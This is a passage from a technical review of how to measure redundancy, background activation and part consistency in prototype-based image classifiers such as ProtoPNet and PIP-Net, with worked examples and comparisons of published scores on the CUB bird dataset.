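Comparing the features that the prototypes matched avoids both problems. Schlinge and colleagues compare both these features and the prototypes themselves. If two prototypes peak in the same cell, they have matched the same feature vector, so the distance between their matches is zero however different the prototypes are. Another option is to compare the prototypes' responses to the training photographs, as ProtoPShare does to find prototypes to merge.

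### Measuring overlap with the Distinctiveness score

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measure repetition directly in the photograph. For each prototype of the correct class, they enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph and draw a box of fixed size around its peak. They then compute the intersection over union (IoU) for every pair of boxes, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With K prototypes there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The score is

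Distinctiveness = 1 − average IoU over all pairs and all test photographs

The main comparison uses boxes a quarter of the image size. If that refers to the side length, each box on a 224-pixel photograph measures 56 by 56 pixels. Suppose two boxes lie on the wing, one 28 pixels to the right of the other, and a third lies on the head and overlaps neither. The two wing boxes share 28 × 56 = 1,568 pixels and together cover 4,704, so their IoU is 1/3. The other two pairs have an IoU of 0, so the average over the three pairs is 1/9 and the Distinctiveness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

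Zhu and colleagues trained six models on CUB, using DINOv2 ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, as the backbone. Their own model gets its prototypes by clustering image patches. EvalProtoPNet is the improved network that Huang and colleagues proposed with their evaluation method. The last two columns convert each score into the equivalent number of fully overlapping pairs in an average photograph.

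| Model | Score (%), 3 prototypes per class | Score (%), 5 prototypes per class | Overlapping pairs, out of 3 | Overlapping pairs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 5.90 | 10.34 | 2.82 | 8.97 |
| ProtoPNet | 5.77 | 11.99 | 2.83 | 8.80 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 25.67 | 72.12 | 2.23 | 2.79 |
| TesNet | 41.24 | 81.93 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| ProtoPool | 87.59 | 89.62 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 86.44 | 94.45 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

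A ProtoPNet score of 11.99 means the boxes almost always coincide. For example, a model would get this score if all five prototypes marked the same spot in seven out of ten photographs and four of the five did so in the rest. Accuracy is again a poor indicator of this overlap, since all six models were between 88.1% and 90.8% accurate with five prototypes per class.

With five prototypes per class, the models ranked in the same order on two other transformer backbones, so the large differences between them do not depend on one backbone. Small differences deserve less trust, because Zhu and colleagues report a score of 96.74 instead of 94.45 for their full model in a separate experiment on the parts of their method, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

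These results may not carry over to the original ProtoPNet, which uses a convolutional backbone. In the examples Zhu and colleagues show, the transformer version's strongest activation lies mostly outside the bird, so its prototypes may often coincide on the background.

### How box size and the number of prototypes change the score

A larger box lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, even though the prototypes stay where they are. In the example with two peaks 28 pixels apart and a third far away, the score changes as follows:

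| Side of box | IoU of the two close boxes | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels | 0 | 1.00 |
| 56 pixels | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 112 pixels | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Zhu and colleagues repeated their comparison with several box sizes, and their model still performed better than the others they tested. A score is still hard to interpret without its box size, because a small enough box can make any two peaks look distinct unless they coincide exactly.

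Box overlap also depends on the grid spacing. In ProtoPNet's original 7 by 7 grid, neighboring cells are 32 pixels apart, so 56-pixel boxes centered on them have an IoU of 0.27. Boxes two cells apart do not touch, so prototypes on opposite ends of the same wing would count as fully distinct. The cells of DINOv2 ViT-B are only 14 pixels apart, and boxes on neighboring cells have an IoU of 0.60.

The number of prototypes has an even larger effect on the score. If one pair coincides in every photograph and no other boxes overlap, the score is 67% with three prototypes, 90% with five and 98% with ten, because the same overlap is averaged over more pairs. One fully coinciding pair in nearly every photograph would produce ProtoPool's score of 89.62, even though that score may sound like almost no repetition.

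TesNet's score nearly doubled, from 41.24 to 81.93, when the number of prototypes per class rose from three to five, but its overlap barely changed, from 1.76 to 1.81 full pairs per photograph. The added prototypes seem to cover new places, while the existing repetition remained. In ProtoPNet, the overlap rose from 2.83 to 8.80 pairs, so the added prototypes mostly overlapped with others. Scores are therefore comparable only between models with the same number of prototypes. The ranking can also change with that number. ProtoPool was slightly ahead of Zhu and colleagues' model with three prototypes per class and behind it with five.

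Both the box and the single peak simplify the heatmap. A prototype that responds to the whole bird gets the same box as one that responds to the beak. Schlinge and colleagues use a measure that follows the shape of the activation. They rescale each map from 0 to 1, keep the cells above 0.5, and compute 1 minus the IoU of the two remaining regions.

However, both methods assign a region to every prototype, including those that match nothing. If the bird's feet are hidden, a foot prototype's map still peaks somewhere, perhaps on a branch, and that peak counts as a distinct region. Limiting the comparison to the most active prototypes reduces this problem, but it could also make repetition look more common, because the most active prototypes may include several on one very distinctive region.

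### High scores from the background

Five prototypes on five different patches of water would have a perfect Distinctiveness score. Zhu and colleagues warn of this, and their example heatmaps show that ProtoPool sometimes marks the background despite its high score.

One of their experiments shows how little the distinctiveness score can change when a model gets much worse. They trained a version of their model without the step that removes background patches before clustering. Accuracy dropped from 91.0% to 64.3%, and consistency, the share of prototypes that mark the same annotated part across different photographs, fell from 66.4% to 28.4%. Distinctiveness fell only from 96.7% to 92.7%, still higher than any competing model's score in their main comparison.

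A low score is therefore strong evidence of repetition, but a high score shows only that the peaks are apart. A separate test with a foreground mask is needed to check whether the peaks lie on the bird.

### The same place but a different property

Overlap can also exaggerate redundancy, because two prototypes may respond to different properties of the same patch. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* offers a way to check. The method changes one property of a photograph at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture) and measures how much the prototype's similarity falls at the same location:

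importance in one photograph = similarity before the change − similarity after it

The method averages these values over all training photographs to describe the prototype in general. It weights each photograph by its original similarity to the prototype, so photographs without the relevant feature hardly count. Each prototype then has five importance values, and the distance between two prototypes' sets of values shows whether they rely on the same properties.

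Four prototypes of the white pelican look much alike to a person, but in one test photograph the first relied mostly on shape and contrast, the third on texture, and the second and fourth on hue. So only the second and fourth seem to repeat each other.

Most of the 93 visually similar pairs had similar importance values, so they are probably redundant. In a few pairs, the distance between the values was about 0.7, and the study treats these prototypes as complementary. Vectors this close together may differ so much in importance because ProtoPNet's similarity changes steeply near a perfect match. With ε = 0.0001, a patch that matches one prototype exactly has a similarity of 9.2 to it, but only 3.8 to another prototype at a distance of 0.15.

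The test does not fully separate the five properties, because smoothing away texture can also blur a shape. The researchers tuned the changes so that each one moved the network's features by the same amount on average, but stronger or weaker changes might produce different importance values.

### The Diversity score

Neither vectors nor boxes show whether the prototypes are spread evenly over the bird. For instance, two groups of prototypes could sit on the left and right ends of the wing and leave every other part with no prototypes. Lin and Wright's Diversity score assigns a prototype to a part if the prototype's activated region covers more than a set share of that part (20% in their experiments on CUB). A prototype can belong to several parts or to none.

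The score combines two quantities. Redundancy is the IoU between the activated regions of prototypes assigned to the same part, averaged first over the pairs for each part and then over the parts. Two prototypes on separate patches of the wing therefore do not count as redundant. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a measure best known from studies of income inequality, applied to the number of prototypes per part. If part i has cᵢ prototypes, there are K parts, and μ is the average number of prototypes per part, then

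Imbalance = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2K²μ)

Diversity = 1 − (Redundancy + Imbalance) / 2

The bird from the previous section has six prototypes on the wing and one each on the head, breast, tail and feet, an average of 2 across the five parts. The wing's count differs by 5 from each of the other four, and the double sum counts every difference twice, so it comes to 40. The Imbalance is 40 / (2 × 25 × 2) = 0.4.

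Suppose the wing prototypes have an average IoU of 0.8. The other parts have only one prototype each and therefore no pairs to average. Lin and Wright do not specify how to treat such parts, and the choice matters:

- If the calculation leaves them out, Redundancy is 0.8 and Diversity is 1 − (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.40.
- If each of them counts as zero, Redundancy is 0.8/5 = 0.16 and Diversity is 1 − (0.16 + 0.4)/2 = 0.72.

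If each of the five parts had two prototypes with an IoU of 0.1 between them, Redundancy would be 0.1, Imbalance would be 0, and Diversity would be 0.95 under either rule.

Lin and Wright compared their model with three others on CUB. They trained theirs with and without a penalty for background activation. PixPNet is a variant that ties prototypes more closely to particular pixels. Coverage, their companion measure, is high when most prototypes lie on some part and most parts have a prototype.

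| Model | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 |
| Lin and Wright's model | 0.277 | 0.589 |
| Lin and Wright's model, with background penalty | 0.427 | 0.596 |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 |

They do not report Redundancy and Imbalance separately, but the formula limits the values each can take. ProtoPNet's score of 0.152 means the two add up to about 1.70. With 15 parts, Imbalance cannot exceed 0.93, so Redundancy must be at least 0.76. ProtoPNet's prototypes on the same part therefore covered largely the same pixels. For PixPNet the sum is 1.10, which could come from heavy overlap, uneven counts or both.

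PixPNet has the highest Diversity but the lowest Coverage. This can happen because Diversity is calculated only from prototypes that are on a part. For example, if five of ten prototypes each marked a different one of five parts and the other five marked the background, Diversity would be a perfect 1 and Coverage would be 0.67.

Lin and Wright's results on forged faces may show the same effect. In the case they illustrate, eight of ten ProtoPNet prototypes were on the background and two were on the cheeks. Yet ProtoPNet's Diversity on that dataset was 0.312, twice its score on birds, although the assignment threshold differed between the two datasets.

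Very broad activation can also raise the score. Ten identical prototypes that each activate on the whole bird would belong to every part, so the counts would be even. Redundancy would be 1 and Imbalance 0, giving a Diversity of 0.5. This is higher than the score of any model in the table, even though nine of the ten prototypes are redundant. Reporting Redundancy and Imbalance separately would solve this problem.

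The assignment threshold also affects the result, as Lin and Wright acknowledge. If one prototype covers 25% of the wing and another covers 60%, a threshold of 20% assigns both to the wing and counts their overlap. At 50%, the threshold Lin and Wright used for faces, only the second is assigned to the wing, so the overlap is not counted. The method also needs the area of each part, but CUB marks each part with a single point, and the paper does not explain how it derived areas from these points.

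### Grouping named concepts by meaning

Synonyms such as "decorative" and "ornamental" need a different test, because training can push their concept vectors apart. That training does not affect a separate text encoder, which turns words into vectors according to their meaning. A program can use this encoder to group the concept names by meaning and count the groups in an explanation.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, used this test on a method that describes an image as a weighted mixture of named concepts. It draws on a vocabulary of 15,000 terms from the captions of web images. The test had three steps:

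1. They converted every term into a vector with the text encoder.
2. They grouped the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method. They chose the number of groups with the silhouette score, which compares how close each vector is to its own group and to the nearest other group. This produced 120 groups.
3. For each class of images, they took the 25 most active concepts and counted how many groups these came from.

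The median class had concepts from 16 groups, so nine of its 25 concepts came from a group that another concept already represented. Without calibration, the median was 9 groups. Calibration multiplies each concept's score by a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the image, to keep long lists of synonyms from all scoring highly at once.

These counts depend on how finely the terms are grouped. The count would always be 25 if every term had its own group, and 1 if all the terms shared a single group. Drawn at random from 120 equally large groups, 25 terms would come from about 23 of them. The terms in a good explanation should probably come from fewer groups, since the concepts that describe a kitchen ought to be related. Comparing 16 with 9 is more informative than either number alone because both counts use the same groups.

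Related terms are not always redundant. One group contained "staring", "gazing" and "observing", but also "focused" and "admiring". Another contained "glass door" and "old window". In a vocabulary for birds, "black bill" and "yellow bill" might well be grouped together, although bill color could distinguish one species from another.

The test can also miss repetition, because it compares only the concepts' names. It would probably put the wing and tail concepts in separate groups, even though Saralajew and colleagues traced both to the bird's head. A large number of groups also does not mean that the concepts are relevant. For the class "rickshaw", the most active concepts in Peirone and colleagues' method included "tokyo", "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery".

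Any method that compares concepts in pairs can also miss a concept that repeats a combination of several others. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) are clearly different, but the third is a mixture of the first two. Peirone and colleagues tested for this with a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors and how much of the total variation each accounts for. In a vocabulary of 2,139 concepts for describing videos, 343 directions accounted for 90% of the variation.

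They then kept 343 concepts, chosen to repeat one another as little as possible, and measured how well the method's scores for similarity between videos correlated with people's judgments. The correlation fell from 0.563 to 0.514. With 79 concepts, enough to account for half of the variation, it was 0.421. Much of the vocabulary was therefore redundant, but some of the discarded concepts carried information of their own.

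## Finding concepts that fall on the background or the outline

Two prototypes can be clearly distinct and still both fall outside the bird. Detecting this requires knowing where the bird is. Some measures need only a foreground mask, while others need part locations or part masks, which also show which part a prototype marks and whether it marks the same part in every photograph.

### Measuring activation off the object

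Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, and a bird covers 4,000 of them. A wing prototype's heatmap gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1. The values add up to 1,200 on the bird and 600 off it. Of the 500 pixels with the highest values (the top 5%), 350 lie on the wing and average 0.8. The other 150 lie on a branch behind the bird and average 0.7.

We can compute five scores from this heatmap and a foreground mask. The last column gives the chance level, which is the score to expect from a heatmap unrelated to the bird's position.

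| Score | Calculation | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background Overlap | 150 / 500 | 30% | 60% |
| Object Overlap | 350 / 4,000 | 8.75% | 5% |
| Inside-outside relevance difference | 0.8 − 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Outside-inside relevance ratio | (600 / 6,000) / (1,200 / 4,000) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Background share of total activation | 600 / 1,800 | 33% | 60% |

Schlinge and colleagues compute Background Overlap, Object Overlap and the relevance difference from only the top 5% of pixels. Background Overlap is the share of these pixels that lie off the bird, and Object Overlap is the share of the bird that they cover. The relevance difference is the average value of these pixels on the bird minus their average value off it.

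Schlinge and colleagues adapted the difference from an older ratio, which *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used to measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. The ratio uses averages over all pixels inside and outside the object. It becomes very large when there is hardly any activation on the object, so they switched to a difference to get more stable measurements.

The background share, which Lin and Wright use, also includes weak activation, so it can reveal a heatmap that spreads thinly across the branches. In the example, 495 of the 600 units of background activation come from pixels below the top 5%, which Background Overlap does not count.

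A heatmap can also fall on the wrong part of the bird. For named concepts, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of positive activation inside the named part, such as the bill for "black bill". This score, the Energy Pointing Game, needs a mask for each part. If the mask covers the whole bird instead, the score equals 1 minus the background share.

On CUB, five of the six concept bottleneck models tested predicted the concepts with 95% or 96% accuracy, yet the average share of activation in the right region was only 26% to 40% when measured with Grad-CAM, a general heatmap method. For the standard concept bottleneck model, the share was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with a more detailed variant of it, and 22% with a third method. The ranking of the models also changed, with one model coming last under Grad-CAM and tying for first under the third method. A low share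 may therefore be due to the heatmap method as much as to the concept.

### Chance levels and cropping

If a bird fills 20% of a photograph, a random heatmap has a Background Overlap of about 80%. Cropping the photograph to the bird's bounding box removes much of the background, so if the bird fills half of the box, a random heatmap scores about 50%. Such a crop makes every model look better, even one whose prototypes have nothing to do with the bird.

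Dividing the score by its chance level corrects for this. A Background Overlap of 40% is 0.5 times the chance level in the full photograph but 0.8 times in the crop, so the same score is much less impressive in the crop. Papers that report only the raw score should at least state how much of the average image is background.

The same correction matters when comparing datasets. In CBM-Bench, the Energy Pointing Game scores were about 40% or less on CUB, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. The last two are datasets of everyday objects with part masks. Pascal-Part has smaller parts, so its chance level is lower. If a part fills 1% of the image, a score of 5% is five times the chance level, but if a part fills 20%, a score of 40% is only twice the chance level.

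Cropping also changes what a network learns. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks with and without it. Accuracy on CUB was 68.6% with cropping and 63.5% without it for ProtoPNet, and 74.4% and 71.8% for PIP-Net. When trained on uncropped photographs, ProtoPNet also had 82 negative weights for every 100 positive ones, compared with 16 after cropping, so its scores depended much more on evidence against a species. A good result on cropped photographs is therefore weak evidence about a network that has to work without a bounding box.

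The relevance ratio compares averages per pixel, so its chance level is 1 for any crop, but it still depends on an accurate outline. *Analyzing Classifiers* had only bounding boxes, and it warns that the box around a slim object at an angle, such as an airplane taking off, contains a lot of background. Activation on the sky inside the box then counts as activation on the airplane.

### Measuring how much of the bird the prototypes cover

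The scores so far judge one prototype at a time. Coverage and Comprehensiveness judge a whole set of prototypes.

For Coverage, Lin and Wright assign prototypes to parts using part masks, as they do for Diversity. Precision is the share of prototypes that belong to at least one part, and recall is the share of parts that have at least one prototype. Then

Coverage = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

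If seven of ten prototypes lie on parts and together they reach six of 15 parts, precision is 0.7, recall is 0.4 and Coverage, which combines the two, is 0.51. Coverage would also be 0.51 if precision were 0.4 and recall were 0.7, but six of the ten prototypes would then miss every part, instead of three. Lin and Wright report only Coverage, so with ProtoPNet's score of 0.443, anywhere from 0% to 72% of its prototypes could miss every part.

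The rule for assigning prototypes can also hide background activation, because it measures how much of the part the activation covers, not how much of the activation lies on the part. Suppose a prototype activates on 1,000 pixels, 30 of which fall on a beak of 100 pixels. It covers 30% of the beak, more than the required 20%, so it counts as a beak prototype even if the other 970 pixels show sky. Conversely, a small, precise match on a wing tip may cover too little of the wing to count. This may be why Lin and Wright's penalty for background activation barely raised Coverage, even though their example heatmaps became much tighter.

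Comprehensiveness, which Zhu and colleagues introduced alongside Distinctiveness, needs only a foreground mask. It rescales each activation map of the correct class from 0 to 1 and keeps the area above a threshold. It then combines these areas, computes their IoU with the bird, and averages the result over all test photographs.

Suppose five prototypes together cover 3,000 pixels, 2,400 of them on a bird of 4,000 pixels. The prototypes and the bird together cover 4,600 pixels, so the Comprehensiveness score is 2,400 / 4,600, or 0.52. If the five prototypes instead marked separate spots of 200 pixels each, all on the bird, the score would be only 0.25, even though none of them fell on the background. Five prototypes that each marked the whole bird would get a perfect 1. Comprehensiveness is therefore best read together with Distinctiveness, which would show that these five prototypes mark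 the same area.

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, ProtoPNet scored very low on Comprehensiveness. TesNet did best among the earlier networks, and the researchers' own model did better still. They repeated the test with several thresholds, which is necessary because a lower threshold enlarges every area.

### Consistency and stability

A prototype may lie on the bird in every photograph but on the head in one and the belly in another. Huang and colleagues test for this with a 72-by-72-pixel box around each prototype's peak. A prototype is consistent if the same annotated part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass.

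For example, if a species has 30 test photographs, the beak has to fall inside the box in at least 24 of them. Even an accurate prototype fails if its part is out of sight in more than six of the photographs.

ProtoPNet's consistency score was between 15.1% and 31.6% on five convolutional backbones, and TesNet's was between 46.8% and 63.1%. Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore failed to mark one part reliably. In one example, a prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo stayed on the head in 97% of photographs, while another moved between the wing, belly and feet. The score does not measure how many of the unreliable prototypes were on the background.

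It can also miss prototypes that lie just off the bird. The box extends 36 pixels from the peak in each direction, so a prototype that always peaks in the sky 30 pixels in front of the beak counts as a beak prototype. In cropped photographs, a prototype that always peaks near the center might also pass, because the bird's body is usually there.

The stability score uses the same boxes. Huang and colleagues add random noise to each photograph and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. If the parts stay the same in 21 of 30 photographs, the prototype's stability is 70%. The network's score is the average over all prototypes.

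A prototype on the background can do very well on this test. If its box contains no parts before or after the noise, the two lists match and the photograph counts as stable. This could explain why stability was so much higher than consistency for two methods in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with DINOv2 ViT-B and five prototypes per class. Deformable ProtoPNet had a consistency of only 2.8% but a stability of 80.4%. ProtoPNet, whose example heatmaps lay mostly off the bird, had a consistency of 1.3% and a stability of 63.8%. Leaving out photographs in which both boxes are empty would remove this effect.

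### ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net compared

Schlinge and colleagues applied several of these scores to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. All three networks used the same ResNet-50 backbone with a 7 by 7 grid, and photographs cropped to the bounding box. ProtoPNet had its usual 2,000 prototypes and ProtoPool had 205. PIP-Net, which like ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, started with 2,048 and still used about 858 after training.

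For each test photograph, the researchers examined the five most active prototypes. They made the heatmaps with Prototypical Relevance Propagation rather than by enlarging the activation map. This method traces a prototype's similarity score back through the network to the pixels that contributed to it. They averaged the results over four runs with different splits of the training data. The background results come only from CUB because the other datasets lack the masks and part locations needed to compute the scores.

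ProtoPool had the highest Background Overlap and ProtoPNet the lowest. The relevance difference was nearly the same for all three networks. Consistency was low for all three, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. ProtoPNet's own rule for pruning background prototypes hardly changed its scores.

The researchers attribute ProtoPNet's better result to its class-specific prototypes. Many species appear against the same backgrounds, so a background makes a good shared prototype but a poor class-specific one. This is plausible, but the networks differ in other ways, and the other datasets do not fit the explanation well. For two datasets of animal photographs that lack masks, the researchers judged the heatmaps by eye. ProtoPool's prototypes stayed on the animals better than they had on the birds, while PIP-Net's shifted towards the background. If sharing were the main cause, both networks should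 have changed in the same direction.

The ranking may also depend on the setup. None of the networks reached its usual accuracy, and PIP-Net normally uses a much finer 28 by 28 grid. ProtoPNet's off-target heatmaps with DINOv2 suggest that its advantage does not hold for every backbone.

The low consistency is hard to compare with Huang and colleagues' results because the two scores are calculated differently. Huang and colleagues check whether a prototype marks any one part at least 80% of the time, while Schlinge and colleagues average how often it marks each part. A prototype that marks the beak in every photograph and the eye in half of them passes Huang and colleagues' test, but its average over these two parts is 75%. If the other 13 parts count as zeros, the average is 10%. Schlinge and colleagues do not specify whether they count those parts.

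### What keeping the top 5% of pixels does to the scores

Keeping the top 5% of pixels in a 224 by 224 image always leaves about 2,509 pixels, the area of roughly two and a half grid cells, whether the prototype matches a large wing, a tiny beak or nothing. If the beak covers 500 pixels, at least 80% of the kept pixels must lie elsewhere. Some may well fall on the sky, which gives the beak prototype a worse Background Overlap than a wing prototype that is no more accurate.

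The cut also explains why the relevance difference was so similar for all three networks. It removes the weak pixels on both the bird and the background, and the strong ones that remain have similar values in both places. In the wing example, the difference is 0.1 with the cut and 0.2 without it. Schlinge and colleagues also suspect the cut. The formula does not account for how many pixels lie on each side, so the near-equal scores do not support their interpretation that the networks' focus is balanced between bird and background. If all the remaining pixels had the same value, the difference would be 0 whether 5% or 95% of them were on the background.

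Object Overlap can also help estimate how much of a prototype falls on the background. The researchers report that prototypes covered about one tenth of the bird and take this as a sign that each one marks a limited region, but the cut alone limits the region to 5% of the image. A random heatmap would cover 5% of the bird, so the kept pixels fell on the bird about twice as often as chance. If the bird fills 40% of the crop, about 80% of the kept pixels lie on it and 20% on the background.

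This calculation gives a rough average that doesn't distinguish between the three networks, but it suggests that their prototypes were much better than random at finding the bird. The relevance difference and the low consistency don't show this.

### Activation along the outline

A foreground mask has a sharp edge, but ProtoPNet's grid cells, each 32 by 32 pixels, are too coarse to follow it. Suppose the bird is a disc with a radius of 64 pixels in the center of a 224-pixel image. It touches 21 of the 49 cells, but only five lie entirely inside it. The other 16 contain some background, though only a sliver in four of them.

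Each cell has only one feature vector, so a high score in a border cell could come from either side of the outline. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph makes it smoother but adds no information about where the match lies within the cell.

Some tests reduce the mask to the grid instead. *DisParQ* (2026) assigns each cell to the object or the background, whichever fills more of it. On a 7 by 7 grid, the bird gets nine cells, or 18% of the image, although the disc covers 25.6%. Four more cells count as background even though the bird fills 48% of each. A finer grid reduces these errors. *DisParQ* also enlarges its part masks slightly so that a match just beside a part still counts.

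None of the scores above separates the outline from the rest of the image. The following test is an illustration of how to do so, not an established measure. It draws a band that extends 16 pixels, half a grid cell, on either side of the outline. For the disc, the band is the ring between radius 48 and radius 80:

π · (80² − 48²) / 224² = 12,868 / 50,176 = 25.6%

A prototype with 70% of its activation in the band has about 2.7 times the chance level (70 / 25.6). The table compares this prototype with a wing prototype. The last column assumes that activation is spread evenly within the band, 56% of which lies outside the bird.

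| | Inside the band's inner edge | In the band | Beyond the band | Total on the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 14.4% | 25.6% | 59.9% | 74.4% |
| Outline prototype | 20% | 70% | 10% | 49% |
| Wing prototype | 70% | 25% | 5% | 19% |

Only the band measurement shows that the outline prototype's activation follows the edge. Its background share is 49%, well below the chance level of 74.4%, so the prototype looks acceptable on that measure alone.

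To find the outline of a real bird, a program can expand the mask by 16 pixels, shrink the original mask by 16 pixels, and take the band between the two results. But legs, beaks and tail tips are often thinner than 32 pixels and disappear when the mask shrinks, so they lie entirely within the band. A good beak prototype would then be counted as an outline prototype. Dividing the band into eight sectors around the bird would help distinguish the two, because a beak prototype should activate in one or two sectors and an outline prototype in most of them.

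Activation that clearly falls on the background may still be useful. Lin and Wright got better accuracy when they allowed prototypes a moderate share of background activation than when they allowed almost none. They suggest that a strict limit excludes useful features at the edge of the bird.

### Prototypes that separate neighboring objects

In object detection, activation between objects can be useful. A detection model has to draw a box around every object in a photograph, so it must tell neighboring objects of the same class apart. In *ProtoP-OD*, Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues (2024) added prototypes to such a model and found that some acted as separators between objects.

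In a photograph of children, separate prototypes marked the bodies, the heads, the ties and the space between people. Where teddy bears overlapped, two prototypes focused on the edges between them. In a bowl of apples, one prototype marked the fruit while others marked the boundaries, and in a bookcase one marked the space above and below the books. The spaces between the people and around the books would fall outside a foreground mask, but the edges between the teddy bears would fall inside a mask covering all the bears.

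The model's training encourages this kind of activation. Each prototype belongs to one class, fixed before training, and the prototypes compete at each location, so a high value for one lowers the others. An alignment loss favors high activation of the correct class's prototypes near each object. Because the loss has no object mask, it defines "near" with a bell-shaped weight centered on the object's bounding box, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the box's width and height.

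About 99% of this weight falls inside the box, but the box also contains whatever is visible around and between the object's parts. Prototypes are therefore rewarded for covering background too. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues note that prototypes of the more common classes end up covering the background areas. In a version with fewer prototypes, a single "person" prototype covered both torsos and background.

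The examples are a small selection of heatmaps and do not establish that the model needs its separators. The researchers leave it to future work to remove individual prototypes and see how the detections change. A bird classifier has less use for separators because it gives the whole photograph one label.

### Working without masks

Many datasets have no foreground masks, but a segmentation model can often supply them. Lin and Wright used a program to locate 468 points on each photographed face, drew the smallest convex shape around them, and refined its edge with the Segment Anything Model. The mask covers the face but not the rest of the head, so a prototype on the hair or an ear may count as background. This is reasonable for detecting forged faces but would be wrong for identifying people.

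Segmentation models are less reliable for parts. Meinert and colleagues divided the CUB photographs into regions with SAM2, a newer version of that model, and with SLIT, which predicts contour lines. Although they tuned both to produce the same regions in different photographs of a species, regions with the same meaning recurred in only 8.95% of cases with SAM2 and 7.48% with SLIT. Automatic masks may be good enough for Background Overlap, but these regions could not replace part annotations in a consistency test. Errors along the edge of a mask would affect the band test most, because it depends entirely on where the outline is.

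Synthetic images avoid this problem because the program that draws them provides an exact mask for every part. FunnyBirds, for example, has 50 classes of artificial birds built from 26 parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses its masks to identify the parts in the ten patches that most activate each prototype. If the patches show k different combinations of parts, the prototype scores 1/k. A prototype whose patches show nine beaks and one wing therefore scores 0.5, the same as one whose patches show five of each. *ProtoQuant* (2026) also uses FunnyBirds, to test how much a model depends on the background. However, a model that ignores the simple backgrounds in these images may still rely on water or foliage in real photographs.

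The simplest check is to look at the patches that match a prototype best. If part annotations are available, a program can score these patches by purity, which *ProtoQuant* defines as the share of the top ten patches that show the same part; otherwise, a person has to judge them. Ten patches of sky are easy to recognize, but a prototype's best matches are not typical of all its matches. PIP-Net's original purity score was based on the top ten training images, and Schlinge and colleagues found that its prototypes marked parts much less consistently across the whole test set than one would expect from that score.

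Adding ten randomly chosen photographs would make the check much more reliable. Suppose a prototype falls on the background in 30% of photographs, but never in its ten best matches. The best matches would all look fine, but the chance that none of ten random photographs would show the problem is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

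## Checking that the highlighted region carries the evidence

Background Overlap and the other scores in the previous section rely on the heatmap to show which pixels a concept depends on. But a heatmap only shows where on the grid a concept vector matches, and the features there may depend on pixels elsewhere. A prototype's heatmap can highlight the branches behind a bird when the prototype is responding to the bird, or the wing when it is responding to the head. To check for this, a researcher has to change part of the photograph and see whether the prototype's score changes.

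### What an enlarged activation map assumes

Enlarging ProtoPNet's activation map places each cell's score over the corresponding part of the photograph. The highlighted region is accurate only if each score depends mainly on the pixels beneath its cell.

A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it. In a convolutional backbone, the receptive field grows with every layer. If the first layer has 3 by 3 filters, it combines each pixel with its immediate neighbors, so each output depends on 3 by 3 pixels. Each output of a second such layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and layers that shrink the grid speed up the growth. A transformer can already mix information from all patches in its first layer.

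*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) points out that the average receptive field covers the entire photograph in most of the backbones that earlier prototype networks used. The smallest, in VGG19, covers about 70%. ProtoPNet's box nevertheless marks only the area around the strongest 5% of pixels. A cell may still depend mostly on the pixels beneath it, but the drawing method does not check this.

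Carmichael and colleagues also give a simple counterexample, in which an extra layer swaps the rows and columns of the feature grid. Every class score stays the same, because ProtoPNet uses only the largest similarity, wherever it occurs. But the heatmap flips along its diagonal, so a match on a head at the top right now appears over a branch at the bottom left. Convolutional backbones do not rearrange the grid like this, but the example shows that a model can classify an image correctly while its heatmap highlights the wrong region.

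*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that any gradient a user sees in the heatmap probably comes from the enlargement. The box can also mislead. If two distant cells have nearly equal scores, the smallest rectangle around both includes everything between them.

These errors can make a sound prototype look off-target. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) describes a ProtoTree example in which the enlarged maps suggested that the network was comparing tree branches, but more precise methods showed that it was also using the bird. The researchers conclude that enlarged maps often suggest a background bias that largely disappears with better drawing methods. Some of the background prototypes found by looking at heatmaps may therefore be drawing errors.

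### Tracing a score back to its pixels

*This looks more like that* (2021) introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which instead traces the similarity score back to the pixels. At each layer, the method divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed.

For example, if two features contribute 3 and 1 to a similarity of 4, they receive relevance values of 3 and 1. If the first feature depends equally on two pixels, each receives 1.5. The pixels' shares still add up to 4, so the heatmap shows how the score breaks down over the photograph. The full method uses different rules for different types of layers, but the principle is the same.

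SmoothGrads is another way to trace a score. It calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly and averages the result over several noisy copies of the photograph.

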